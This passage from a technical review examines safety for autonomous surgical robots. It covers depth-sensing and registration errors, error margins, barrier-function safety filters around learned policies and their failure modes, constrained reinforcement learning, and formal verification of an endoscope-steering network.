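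An overlap of 0.80 is a loose standard for a safety limit. Suppose a tumour is a disc 20 mm across, and the network draws a smaller disc with the same centre that covers 80% of its area. The drawn radius is √0.8 × 10 = 8.9 mm, so the outline lies 1.1 mm inside the true edge. If the whole error were on one side, the gap there would be larger. Another network in the review, ENDOANGEL, covered all the cancerous tissue in ten ESD videos. It therefore avoided the more dangerous error of leaving cancer outside the outline, although an outline that was far too large would also have covered all the cancer.

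For depth, a stereo endoscope has two lenses side by side. A spot on the tissue appears in slightly different places in the two images, and this shift, d pixels, gives the distance

Z = fB/d,

where B is the distance between the lenses and f is the focal length in pixels. An error of Δd in matching the spot changes the distance by about Z²Δd/(fB). With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 5 mm, an error of one pixel shifts a point 50 mm away by 0.5 mm, and a point 100 mm away by 2 mm.

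Stereo works well on easy targets. In *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025), the average error was below 0.5 mm for distances between marked points on a flat ruler. Wet tissue is harder because it has fewer sharp features to match. In *MV-dVRK* (2026), Caccianiga, Prokudin and colleagues tested several methods on freshly removed pig organs that stayed still. With one stereo endoscope, the mean error was 1.6 mm, and the reconstruction came within 1 mm of only 39% of the reference surface. Some of the rest was hidden from that endoscope, and the best method with three endoscopes reached 67%. Even the 1.6 mm figure is favourable, because before measuring the error, Caccianiga and colleagues rescaled each reconstruction and aligned it to the reference, which a robot would not have during an operation.

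Flexible endoscopes usually have a single camera, which cannot distinguish a small nearby object from a large distant one. The single-camera method in the same test was off by 17 to 18 mm on average. *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* (2026) calibrated a different network for surgical images and reported a mean error of 3.4 mm at working distances of 10 to 65 mm. The two tests used different scenes, so comparing them does not show how much the calibration helped. An error of 3.4 mm is still too large for placing a limit inside the thin wall of the colon.

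### Smoke, blood and glare

Stereo matching relies on a spot looking the same through both lenses. Smoke from electric instruments and reflections from wet tissue often make it look different, as *Endoscopic Depth Estimation Based on Deep Learning* (2025) explains. An electric knife produces smoke as it cuts, so the boundary is least reliable during the cut, when its accuracy matters most.

In *Seeing Through Smoke*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Intuitive Surgical by putting pig organs in a sealed chamber, filling it from a smoke machine and comparing stereo depth with and without smoke. The mean difference was 47 mm and the standard deviation was larger, at 61 mm, which suggests that very large errors in some places dominate the average. The reference was the same program's output on smoke-free images, so the 47 mm excludes any error the program makes in clear air.

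Lu and colleagues tried removing the smoke digitally with eight existing methods and their own network, but every one increased the depth error, either slightly or considerably. They suggest that the cleaning may disturb the match between the left and right images. Their network did slightly improve the segmentation of instruments.

*Bridging the Ex-Vivo to In-Vivo Gap* (2025) points out that in living patients, blood, rinsing and pools of fluid create strong reflections and transparent surfaces that are largely absent from standard training images. Errors are therefore likely to be higher during surgery than in tests on clean, removed organs.

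### Scans from before the operation

Cameras show only surfaces. To place a limit around a vessel or tumour inside the liver, the computer can use a CT or MRI scan from before the operation and align it with the patient, a process called registration. By then the liver has changed shape. *PIVOTS* (2025) lists breathing, the heartbeat, instruments and the pressure of the gas that inflates the abdomen among the causes. The camera also shows only a small part of the liver's surface, which leaves little to align the scan with.

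*Depth-Augmented and FE-Free 3D–2D Liver Registration for Laparoscopic Liver AR* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested registration on four patients whose tumours surgeons had located with ultrasound during the operation. The mean error in tumour position was 14.73 mm. It was 31.5 mm in one patient, whose liver had twisted and was mostly out of view, and averaged 9.14 mm in the other three. The tests used hand-drawn outlines of the liver, so these figures exclude errors from automatic segmentation. Zhang and colleagues warn that a good fit at the surface does not ensure that a tumour underneath is placed correctly. With errors this large, the scan can show a surgeon roughly where to look, but it cannot define a limit for cutting close to the tumour.

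### Tissue that changes shape during the task

A map of the tissue surface takes time to build, and many mapping methods require the tissue to stay still. When a surgeon pulls on the tissue, the map is out of date. Docea, Younis and colleagues (2026) recorded such movements in pig cadavers for *The Dresden Dataset for 4D Reconstruction of Non-Rigid Abdominal Surgical Scenes* and noticed that the tissue kept moving briefly after the instruments stopped. Their scanner could measure the tissue's true shape only before and after each movement. Caccianiga and colleagues also had no reference shape for moving tissue, so their 1.6 mm figure does not measure accuracy during a pull.

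Researchers can use artificial scenes to measure the effect of tissue movement. In the colon videos of *C3VD-DEFCOL* (2026), a standard program located the camera less accurately as the colon deformed more. The videos do not simulate bowel inflation or tool contact, both routine in ESD.

Heat can also move a boundary. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that follows the line between the gallbladder and the liver in pig organs. The group's earlier version planned the whole cut in advance, but the tissue changed shape when the robot applied electrical energy, even where no other instrument touched it. The new version updates the line from current images as the instrument moves. It also has a separate label for the burnt surface where the gallbladder used to be attached, which had caused errors in the earlier network.

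The updated boundary points lay about 0.5 mm from a smooth curve fitted to them. This shows that the boundary was steady, but not that it was correct, because a boundary consistently 2 mm out of place would score just as well. With some of the tested networks, noisy depth readings around the instrument gave the wrong tip position and made the arm oscillate.

### An error budget

The usual remedy is to enlarge every no-go zone by a margin that covers the possible errors. As an illustration, suppose the computer may misplace a lesion by up to 1.5 mm and underestimate its radius by up to 1 mm. Suppose also that each boundary is 0.2 seconds old by the time the filter uses it. Tissue that travels 6.4 mm back and forth with each four-second breath reaches about 5 mm/s, and at that speed it moves 1 mm during the delay. If all three errors point the same way, the margin has to be

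1.5 + 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5 mm.

Suppose two such lesions are 6 mm apart, edge to edge. Each zone grows by 3.5 mm, so the two overlap by 1 mm and leave no permitted path. The filter protects both lesions by forbidding the cut. A margin of 2 mm would open a corridor 2 mm wide, but if every error reached its maximum, the knife could go 1.5 mm into a lesion.

Better sensing eases this trade-off. Halving the delay reduces the margin to 3 mm, where the zones just touch, and any further gain in accuracy opens a path between them. Another option is to predict the movement, since breathing and heartbeat are fairly regular, though a cough would not follow the predicted rhythm. Prediction matters greatly in injections under the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Arikan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Motion Compensation in Autonomous Robotic Subretinal Injections*,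 found that a needle moving out of step with the retina missed its target and injected into the gel that fills the eye. Wu, Esfandiari and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enhanced Robotic Subretinal Injection with Real-Time Retinal Motion Compensation*, trained a network to predict the retina's movement and synchronised the needle with it, in simulation and in pig eyes.

Sudden corrections to the boundary cause a different problem. The proof behind the barrier condition requires the gap to change smoothly, but a new image can instantly move the estimated boundary past the knife. If the computer then places the tip 3 mm inside a zone and α is 2 per second, the filter commands a retreat at 6 mm/s, so a false depth reading can move an instrument that was safe all along. If the tip is directly between two overlapping zones, the two conditions require it to move in opposite directions. The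 quadratic program then has no solution, and the robot needs a separate rule for what to do.

### A safety band above the retina

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures distance from reflected light, much as ultrasound uses echoes, and can resolve differences of micrometres. In *A Shared Control Architecture for Vitreoretinal Surgery with Safety Guarantee*, Piccinelli, Vesentini and colleagues used OCT for vitreous shaving, in which a surgeon trims the gel close to the retina. Going too close can tear the retina, but staying too far away leaves gel behind.

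An OCT fibre inside the instrument first scans a 6 mm by 6 mm square of retina in 90 seconds. The computer fits a smooth surface to the readings and places two boundaries 0.8 mm and 1.2 mm above it. Two barrier conditions keep the instrument's tip between these boundaries. The surgeon steers, and the handle pushes back in proportion to the tip's distance from the midpoint between the boundaries.

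In an eye removed from a pig, the tip never left the band after entering it, according to distances the filter calculated from the stored surface. The result therefore shows that the filter worked correctly with its model. The fibre's readings during the task mostly agreed with the model but included a few very large errors. Piccinelli and colleagues preferred the stored surface partly because of these errors and partly because the fibre measures only straight ahead, while the nearest part of the retina may be to one side.

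Their paper describes the reconstruction as real-time, but the band stays in the position set from the first scan. If the retina moved 0.8 mm towards the instrument, the tip could touch it while both conditions were still satisfied. Heartbeat and breathing cannot cause such a movement in a removed eye, and the researchers leave retinal deformation to future work.

One experienced surgeon also tried the system on an artificial eye. The typical (root-mean-square) deviation from the intended 1 mm distance was 250 micrometres without the filter and 115 with it. Adding force on the handle barely changed this, to 114 micrometres. The improvement from the filter is large, but it was measured with only one surgeon and a retina that did not move.

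### Worst-case margins

A worst-case method requires a hard limit on the error. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes such a limit and uses it to define every state the robot might be in. A command that is safe for all of those states is safe for the true one. The 3.5 mm margin in the error budget follows the same logic. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adds a robustness term to the barrier condition and proves that the safety guarantee then holds for the original safe set when errors are small, but only for an enlarged set when they are larger. A very large term strengthens the guarantee but makes the commands fluctuate sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimate.

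These guarantees hold at every moment as long as the errors stay within the limit. In surgery, it is hard to find a limit that the errors never exceed and that still leaves the robot room to work. Covering just the average error in the smoke experiment would require a 47 mm margin, which would close most of the workspace. A practical worst-case margin therefore has to exclude images with errors this large, and the robot needs another way to recognise those images and stop.

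### Probabilistic margins

A probabilistic method accepts a small chance that the error will exceed the margin. Suppose each error stays within its limit in the error budget (1.5, 1 and 1 mm) 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, their combined 95% limit is √(1.5² + 1² + 1²) = 2.06 mm. This leaves a corridor 1.9 mm wide between the two lesions. But if smoke or blood causes both the position and size errors, those errors are not independent, and this margin is too small.

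*VisionSafeEnhanced VPC* applies the idea to a robot arm that holds the camera and must keep the instrument in view. Friction, flexing and errors in the arm's measured geometry make the image move differently from the controller's prediction. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that learns from past examples, estimates this discrepancy for each new command, along with its standard deviation σ. The controller uses the estimate to correct its prediction and shrinks the permitted circle in the image from radius r to r − βσ, where β is a chosen multiplier. This keeps the instrument farther from the edge when the estimate is less certain.

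A second condition, called a chance constraint, requires the instrument to stay in the circle with at least a chosen probability p. In the controller this becomes

e + κσ ≤ r,

where e is the predicted distance from the centre of the circle and κ is a number that depends on p. For p = 99%, κ is 2.33. If r is 300 pixels and σ is 20 pixels, the predicted position has to be within about 253 pixels of the centre. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and treats the edge of the circle as nearly straight, which is reasonable only when σ is small compared with r. The paper gives no numerical value for p, so the strength of its promise is unknown.

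In simulation, with 10% errors in the arm's geometry, the scissors stayed in view 61.73% of the time without a visibility limit, 98.97% with an ordinary limit, and 99.98% with one that allowed for uncertainty. In a test of a commercial surgical robot, the Toumai, on a surgical drape with three spheres sewn to it, the target point stayed in view 99.92% of the time. At that rate, it would be out of view for about three seconds in an hour. On the first part of the task, a controller that constantly recentred the image kept the point in view 100% of the time, but its cumulative penalty for motion was about 20 times as high, and the view shook. Smoke or blood can still hide an instrument that is inside the frame.

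The chance constraint applies to each time step separately, so small risks add up. If each of 500 steps independently had a 99% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that all 500 stayed within it would be below 1%. A simple way to guarantee 99% for the whole sequence is to require 99.998% at each step, which raises κ from 2.33 to 4.11. The margin then depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where 50 initial samples and a window of the 30 most recent ones provide almost no evidence.

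Conformal prediction does not assume that errors follow a bell curve. An engineer measures the error in each of a set of calibration cases and sorts the errors by size. With 99 cases, the 90th smallest error is a margin that covers the error in a new case with at least 90% probability. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) scales such a margin and subtracts it from the barrier function h, but for teams of robots rather than surgery. Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues describe what they believe is the first use of conformal prediction in surgical guidance in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025). They forecast where instruments will move, but do not use the forecasts to limit a robot.

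Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the calibration cases. Ninety-nine consecutive video frames from one patient do not count as 99 separate cases, because an error in one frame usually persists into the next. Calibration on clean pig tissue also gives no guarantee for a bleeding patient. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which combines conformal error limits with a barrier method, also assumes known equations for the robot's motion and a hard limit on sensor noise.

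## Putting a safety filter around a learned policy

A safety filter uses a policy's commands but needs no information about how the policy produced them. Engineers can therefore leave the trained network unchanged, pass each nominal command through the filter and send only the corrected command to the motors. They can also retrain or replace the policy without redoing the safety proof.

In *SSP*, from March 2026, Hu, Guan and colleagues put the same filter around three surgical controllers. One is a reinforcement-learning policy that loses reward for departing from what a demonstrator did in similar situations. Another is a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. The third, which is not learned, follows a fixed path by choosing a command that reduces its distance from the path at each step.

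### Learning how the robot moves

The filter has to predict how a command will change the gap between the instrument's tip and a no-go zone. Kim and colleagues avoided modelling the arm by relying on a velocity controller. Hu and colleagues instead train a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that outputs how fast the robot's state is changing:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a + ε.

Here s is the position and orientation of the tip, and a is the command. The function f gives the motion that would occur without a command, g gives the effect of each part of the command, and ε is the model's error. The network computes f and g, which can be complicated functions of s, but the command is only multiplied by g. The barrier condition therefore stays linear in a, so the filter remains a quadratic program.

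The network is small, with one hidden layer of 64 units. It learns from 100 demonstrations per task, each 100 steps long. During training, the model is given the first recorded state of a ten-step stretch and predicts the rest from the recorded commands. Small errors build up over the ten steps, so training corrects biases that a one-step comparison might miss.

Hu and colleagues then measure two errors. E_v is the largest difference between the predicted and actual velocity during a run, and E_x is the largest difference between the predicted and actual position one step later. The filter subtracts both from what it would otherwise allow. For a tip at a distance h from a boundary, the condition becomes approximately

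inward speed ≤ α(h − E_x) − E_v.

Suppose again that the gap is 2 mm and α is 2 per second, which would normally permit an approach at 4 mm/s. If E_v is 1 mm/s and E_x is 0.1 mm, the limit drops to 2 × 1.9 − 1 = 2.8 mm/s. The limit reaches zero at a gap of 0.6 mm, so the errors in effect enlarge the no-go zone by 0.6 mm.

A second constraint, which Hu and colleagues call behavioural, keeps the robot close to the demonstrations. Its barrier function is

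h = d² − |s − s_D|²,

where s_D is the nearest state in any demonstration and d is the greatest permitted distance from it. The reason for this limit is that the learned model may be badly wrong in places where it had no data, and the filter would then calculate a "safe" command from a false prediction.

### The theorem and its premises

*SSP* states a theorem that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there, given the learned model and the two measured errors. In the first step of the proof, *SSP* asserts that the behavioural constraint keeps the model's errors within E_x and E_v, but this is an assumption. *SSP* then correctly shows that, within those bounds, the tightened condition implies the ordinary barrier condition for the real robot, and forward invariance follows.

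E_x and E_v are the largest errors in the measured runs, and a new run can produce larger ones. Even if new runs are just like the old ones, the chance that the next run produces a larger error than all n earlier runs is 1 in n + 1, or 1.6% after 60 runs. Staying near the demonstrations would bound the error only with a proven limit on how quickly it can grow between recorded states, which Hu and colleagues don't provide.

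The filter's error margin also affects how the system moves, which changes the model's errors and therefore how large the margin has to be. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) call this a circular dependence in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. In their example, a position x must stay above zero. The learned model is dx/dt = u, but the real system follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so it moves in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts. The calibration runs all use a command that happens to move the system away from the boundary, so they are all safe, and they yield an error margin r. At the boundary, a filter with this margin commands u = r, but the model's error there is 2r, and the system crosses the boundary. They propose updating the policy in stages, collecting new data each time and allowing for how much the error can grow between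 stages.

The measurements in *SSP* suggest that this problem occurs in surgical policies. Hu and colleagues tested four tasks, each with two shapes of no-go zone. Filtering increased the model's velocity error for the diffusion policy in all eight combinations. The error more than quadrupled when the robot picked up a needle near a cylinder, and rose elevenfold when it moved a block near a sphere. A margin taken from unfiltered runs would have been much too small.

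It is also unclear whether the behavioural constraint restricts the robot at all. Hu and colleagues set d to 0.5 without giving a unit, and the distance combines positions with angles. They ran the tests in SurRoL, a simulator of the da Vinci Research Kit whose instrument tasks have a workspace of 10 cm² (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021, *SurRoL*). If d is half a metre, the constraint permits every position in that workspace. If d is half a centimetre, the constraint is strict, but a no-go zone several centimetres wide could block the only permitted route unless some demonstrations went around it.

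The theorem, like Lykkegaard and Jakobsen's early filter, protects only the tip. The suture needle in the simulator is 40 mm long, according to Xu and colleagues, so it can easily hit something that the tip avoids. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) found that guarding the wrist and forearm of a simulated general-purpose arm, as well as its gripper, reduced collisions with stationary objects from 31.31% to 25.19% of runs. Many collisions remained, partly because the filter had to estimate each object's shape and position from camera images.

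Hu and colleagues avoid that source of error by giving the filter the exact position and shape of each zone. They leave finding the zones in images to future work, where errors in locating tissue would add to the errors in the model.

Finally, the theorem assumes continuous correction. The model in *SSP* uses time steps of 0.1 seconds, and Hu and colleagues tried values of α from 5 to 25 per second. If the robot holds each command for a full step, α·dt ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, and values above 1 allow the tip to cross the boundary. On a straight path past a sphere, the average safety margin was about half as large at α = 25 as at α = 5. Hu and colleagues warn that a high α may lead to violations.

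### Results in simulation

Hu and colleagues ran each combination of controller, task and zone 60 times, 20 with each of three random seeds. The table shows the results for the two learned policies with a cylindrical no-go zone. Each cell gives the share of runs without the filter, then with it. "Safe success" means the robot finished the task without entering the zone.

| Task | Reinforcement learning: collisions | Reinforcement learning: safe success | Diffusion policy: collisions | Diffusion policy: safe success |
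|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a needle | 0.50 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.58 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.50 |
| Pick up a needle | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.87 | 1.00 → 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| Retrieve gauze | 0.72 → 0.00 | 0.12 → 0.68 | 0.75 → 0.18 | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Move a block between pegs | 0.57 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.65 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 0.00 → 0.65 |

The filter cut the reinforcement-learning policy's collisions in needle picking from 98% of runs to none and raised safe success from 0% to 87%. The policy also had no collisions with spherical zones. For any one combination, 60 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 4.9%.

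When reaching for a needle, the diffusion policy still collided in 12% of runs and the path follower in 17%. The diffusion policy also collided in 18% of runs when retrieving gauze. These collisions could not have happened if the theorem's premises had held. The filter had the exact locations of the zones, so errors in locating them cannot be the cause. The model's error may have exceeded its bound, the time step may have been too long, or the filter may have found no solution. Hu and colleagues do not investigate which of these caused the collisions.

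They also cite the positive average of each run's smallest margin as evidence that the filtered controllers strictly obeyed the limits. But that average can be positive even when some runs violate the limits. In gauze retrieval with the cylinder, the filtered diffusion policy had a positive average margin and still entered the zone in 18% of runs.

The overall success rate in the results is supposed to count every completed task, and the collision-free rate only those completed without a collision, so the collision-free rate should never be higher. Yet for the filtered path follower in needle picking with the cylinder, the overall rate is 0.78 and the collision-free rate is 0.88. The overall rates for the filtered controllers were probably copied from the unfiltered ones, since the two sets match in every row. The collision-free rates are more informative, but if the overall rates were copied,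 the table does not show how often a filtered robot finished its task after a collision.

### Results on a da Vinci robot

Hu and colleagues transferred the reinforcement-learning policy and the learned model to a real da Vinci Research Kit without retraining. The robot had to pick up a needle or a piece of gauze with a no-go zone in the way. In 10 trials, the unfiltered policy entered the zone every time and the filtered policy never did, but 10 trials are too few to rule out a collision rate of up to about 26% for the filtered policy.

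The zones were large, with a radius of 40 mm for the sphere and a radius of 34 mm and length of 30 mm for the cylinder. A robot can avoid a sphere 8 cm across even if the computer's estimate of its tip position is off by a few millimetres, but that error would matter greatly next to a vessel or in the wall of the colon. Hu and colleagues also simulated the removal of a lung tumour on a phantom, where a sphere with a radius of 90 mm represented the vessels to avoid. The filter steered the tool around the sphere, but the commands came from the path follower rather than a learned policy.

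### Why a filtered policy can fail

Without the filter, the diffusion policy picked up the needle in 99% of runs. With the filter and the cylinder, it picked up the needle safely in only 12% and collided in 5%. In the remaining 83%, it left the protected region unharmed but did not finish the task.

When the filter pushes the instrument sideways around a zone, a policy trained on demonstrations receives observations from places the demonstrations did not cover. Its next command may be wrong, and the filter checks only for safety, so it does not guide the instrument back to the task. The instrument may then drift further from the demonstrations or press against the edge of the zone until the time limit.

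Reinforcement learning may be less affected because the policy visits many more states during training. Hu and colleagues do not test this explanation. The task clearly matters too, since their filtered diffusion policy moved the block safely in 97% of runs when the zone was a sphere.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured the same effect in general robotics. In three simulated tasks near a moving obstacle, a diffusion policy succeeded in 70% to 91% of runs without a filter, depending on how the robot carried out the policy's commands, and in 4% with a CBF filter. On a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person's moving hand, the success rate with a CBF filter was 43%.

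Their alternative brakes the robot along the policy's intended path and never pushes it off that path. The policy's inputs do not include speed, so slowing or stopping the robot does not give it unfamiliar inputs. Braking raised success in the sorting task to 80%, but it helps only if the obstacle moves away, as a hand does. If a blood vessel lies across the path, the robot stops in front of it and stays there.

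Delay makes it harder for a policy to recover from a filter's correction. Many policies plan several commands at once. The one Agarwal tested plans ten at a time and issues them at 20 per second, so it can act for half a second before it takes in the effect of a correction. With the gripper, wrist and forearm all protected, 21.94% of runs avoided the hazard but failed the task, compared with 1.50% without a filter.

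Some filters switch from the policy to a separate safety controller when danger is near, rather than adjusting the policy's command. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows the drawback in a task where a robot must lift an open bag. The switching filter prevented a spill but also kept the policy from lifting the bag.

### Training a policy to cope with corrections

Another approach is to widen the training data so that the policy learns what to do after a correction. In November 2026, Huang, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, again in general robotics, with two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and in every run an obstacle blocked the direct route.

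Huang and colleagues trained all the policies on the same number of demonstrations. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations, which took the direct route, hit the obstacle every time without a filter. A CBF filter prevented every collision, but the robot then finished the task in only 5% to 40% of runs. The researchers replaced three-quarters of the demonstrations with more varied ones, some following curved or offset paths with no obstacle in the way and others going over or around an obstacle. With the same filter, the robot then finished the task safely in 65% to 90% of runs.

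The policies still needed the filter after training on varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues removed it in the sponge task, the policies avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles, but in only 35% to 50% when the obstacles differed from those in training. Varied demonstrations of the sponge task also raised safe success in the drawer task from 5% to 65%, even though the drawer demonstrations were ordinary.

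For surgery, this suggests recording detours on purpose. A surgeon could show several ways to reach a needle on a phantom, including some that go around a vessel. Recording detours would also make the behavioural constraint in *SSP* less restrictive, because the region near the demonstrations would include safe detours. Nobody has yet tested the method on surgical tasks, and demonstrations of cutting can vary less than demonstrations of moving a sponge, because cut tissue cannot be restored for another attempt.

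Limiting a policy's commands can increase its success rate. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies needle injection into the retina on a computer benchmark. While the robot is aiming, it may move and rotate the needle freely. Once the needle is lined up, fixed rules set all sideways and turning motion to zero, and near the target they limit and finally stop the forward motion. Adding these rules to an already trained network raised the share of completed procedures from 12.27% to 90.47%.

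The rules helped keep the needle on its intended line by blocking movements that the current stage of the task never needs, whereas a filter that steers around an obstacle pushes it off that line. The rules also hold for any output of the network and need no model of the robot. But they restrict only the commands, so they do not account for movement of the retina, and they depend on other software to identify the current stage correctly. Accuracy was still limited. The complete system brought the needle within 35 micrometres of the target in 64.40% of cases in the main comparison, and a separately retrained version did so in 75.00%.

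### When no safe command exists

A filter can reach a state where no command satisfies all its constraints. *SSP* enforces the no-go zone and the behavioural constraint together but does not specify what the robot should do if they conflict. Its theorem therefore applies only when the quadratic program has a solution.

Constraints that a robot can satisfy separately may still conflict, so they also need to be checked together. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for a single constraint based on squared distance, the type that *SSP* uses for spheres. The test assumes simple linear equations of motion and commands of unlimited size, and two constraints can each pass it even if a robot cannot satisfy both at once. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*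 (2026), a study of drones, recommends first solving a small linear program to check whether the constraints are compatible. It also suggests reducing speed and accounting for obstacles earlier, which makes conflicts less likely.

A filter can't keep the robot within a boundary if the robot can no longer stop in time. Suppose a tip is 2 mm from the boundary and moving towards it at 20 mm/s, and the robot can slow down by at most 50 mm/s each second. It needs 20²/(2 × 50) = 4 mm to stop, so it will go 2 mm past the boundary. The tip's combination of position and speed was already unsafe, even though its position was still safe. In a simulation of this problem, *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) shows that changing the barrier's settings at this point makes the program solvable again only briefly. The designer has to exclude such states from the safe set beforehand, here by requiring the distance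 to the boundary to be at least the stopping distance.

Researchers have chosen very different ways for the robot to respond when the program fails. The filter that Agarwal tested carries out the policy's original command and records the event. This removes the protection when the robot may need it most, so Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as a measured result rather than a guarantee. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an emergency stop instead in *Your Model Already Knows*. Stopping is often the better choice in surgery, but a stationary instrument can still tear tissue if the patient moves.

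*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on a robot that balances on a ball, adds a slack variable to each constraint, which allows the constraint to be violated at a heavy penalty. The optimisation problem then always has a solution, and any slack above zero means the robot could not meet the original constraint. A surgical robot could alert the surgeon when this happens, but the instrument might already be entering the no-go zone.

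A backup controller can preserve the guarantee. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes that engineers have a simple controller that provably keeps the robot inside a smaller safe region without exceeding its motor limits. If the main program has no solution while the robot is in that region, the backup takes over and keeps it there. For a surgical instrument moving through open space, the backup might switch off the current and withdraw the instrument the way it came in. The same movement could tear tissue if the gripper were holding a vessel or a needle were halfway through a stitch, so each stage of the operation may need a different backup and a separate proof.

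## Training with constraints and verifying the network before use

A safety filter corrects a policy's commands during the operation. Engineers can also train the policy beforehand to avoid dangerous commands, then search the finished network for any that remain. These steps add no computation while the robot is working, and they don't push the policy off its path in the middle of a task, as a filter can. Researchers at the University of Verona and their partners tried this on two simulated tasks, steering an endoscope through a colon and lifting fat off a kidney.

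### A limit on the average cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, each run produces two totals. The reward measures progress on the task, and the cost counts unwanted events, such as touching the wall of the colon. Training looks for the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the average total reward of a run, J_C is its average total cost and d is a limit that the designer chooses. The designer no longer has to decide how many points a collision is worth, only how much contact to accept.

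In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained endoscope controllers this way in a simulated colon that deforms on contact. A capsule 36 mm long and 14 mm wide represents the tip of the endoscope. It moves forward at a constant 3 mm/s, and at each step the policy turns it up, down, left or right, or keeps it straight. The cost is 1 for each time step the capsule touches the wall, and d is 500.

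The usual way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to raise

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and adjusts the price after each batch of runs, for example by the rule

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. If the capsule averages 700 contact steps, the price rises by 200η, and touching the wall becomes more expensive in the next round. If it averages 400, the price falls by 100η, though never below zero. Corsi and colleagues added this to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy only slightly at each update. The combination, Lagrangian PPO, brought the average cost below 500 after about 300 training episodes, while ordinary PPO stayed above it. Policies from both methods reached the end of all four colon models in every trial.

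Because the limit applies to an average, a single run can far exceed it. If nine passages through the colon have 100 contact steps each and the tenth has 4,000, the average is 490, which is within the limit. The cost also measures how long contact lasts, not how hard the capsule pushes. Sliding lightly along the wall for 400 steps adds 400 to the cost, while a push that perforates the wall in a single step adds 1.

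If d is set to zero, the rule can raise λ but never lower it, because a cost that only counts contacts is never negative. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) warn that unchecked growth in λ can make training numerically unstable. They instead use an "epigraph" method, which trains on the worst moment of a run rather than the sum over all moments, so safe steps cannot offset a dangerous one.

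In the simulated task, a human and a robot jointly push an instrument past an obstacle. The researchers trained policies with a sphere as the obstacle and tested them with a cube. Under the better of two methods that used only penalties, the instrument was inside the cube for 1.1% of the time steps. Under the epigraph method it never entered the cube, but it was within 1 cm of the intended path for only 2.8% of the steps, compared with 30.4% under the penalty method. It avoided the cube by taking a wide detour, and there is often no room for one inside a patient. The absence of collisions in these tests also does not prove that a collision is impossible, because the method learns its estimate of the worst moment from simulated runs.

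### Correcting the examples

Another approach is to change the actions from which the policy learns. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn From Safe Experience*, call their version safe experience reshaping. The program first learns the shape of the boundary. When the policy then proposes an unsafe action a during training, the program removes the part that points across the boundary:

a_safe = a − (n·a)n,

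where n is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the boundary. What remains is motion along the boundary, and the policy trains on this corrected action. Fan and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, which included cutting in two dimensions and debridement, the removal of damaged tissue, in three. It led to fewer violations, more completed tasks and faster learning than five other reinforcement-learning methods, among them reward penalties and methods of the Lagrangian type.

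The correction is exact only for flat boundaries. If the tip has to stay inside a sphere with a radius of 10 mm, a 1 mm step tangent to the surface ends 0.05 mm outside it. This error is small, and if the sphere is a no-go zone, the same step moves the tip away from it. More seriously, the finished policy has learned only from corrected actions, so unless the correction also runs during the operation, nothing stops the policy from crossing the boundary in a situation it has not learned to handle.

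*BiliVLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to an endoscope in the bile ducts. Every training image that shows the lens against the wall has the label "backward". These labels teach the policy to retreat, which the capsule in the colon simulation cannot do, but they are still only examples to imitate.

### Searching for an input that breaks a rule

For formal verification, the engineer writes each property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but makes the trained network choose an action that the postcondition forbids.

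The network that Corsi and colleagues verified does not receive the full camera image. Their program divides the image into a grid of four by four squares and gives the network the average brightness of each one, from 0 to 1. The 16 numbers run from x₀ at the top left to x₁₅ at the bottom right. The lamp is at the tip of the endoscope, so nearby wall looks bright and the open channel ahead looks dark. Steering towards a bright area therefore tends to mean steering into the wall. If the upper squares are the four in the top row, the property for the upper wall is:

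if x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all between 0.8 and 1, and x₄ to x₁₅ are all between 0 and 0.6, the network must not choose "up".

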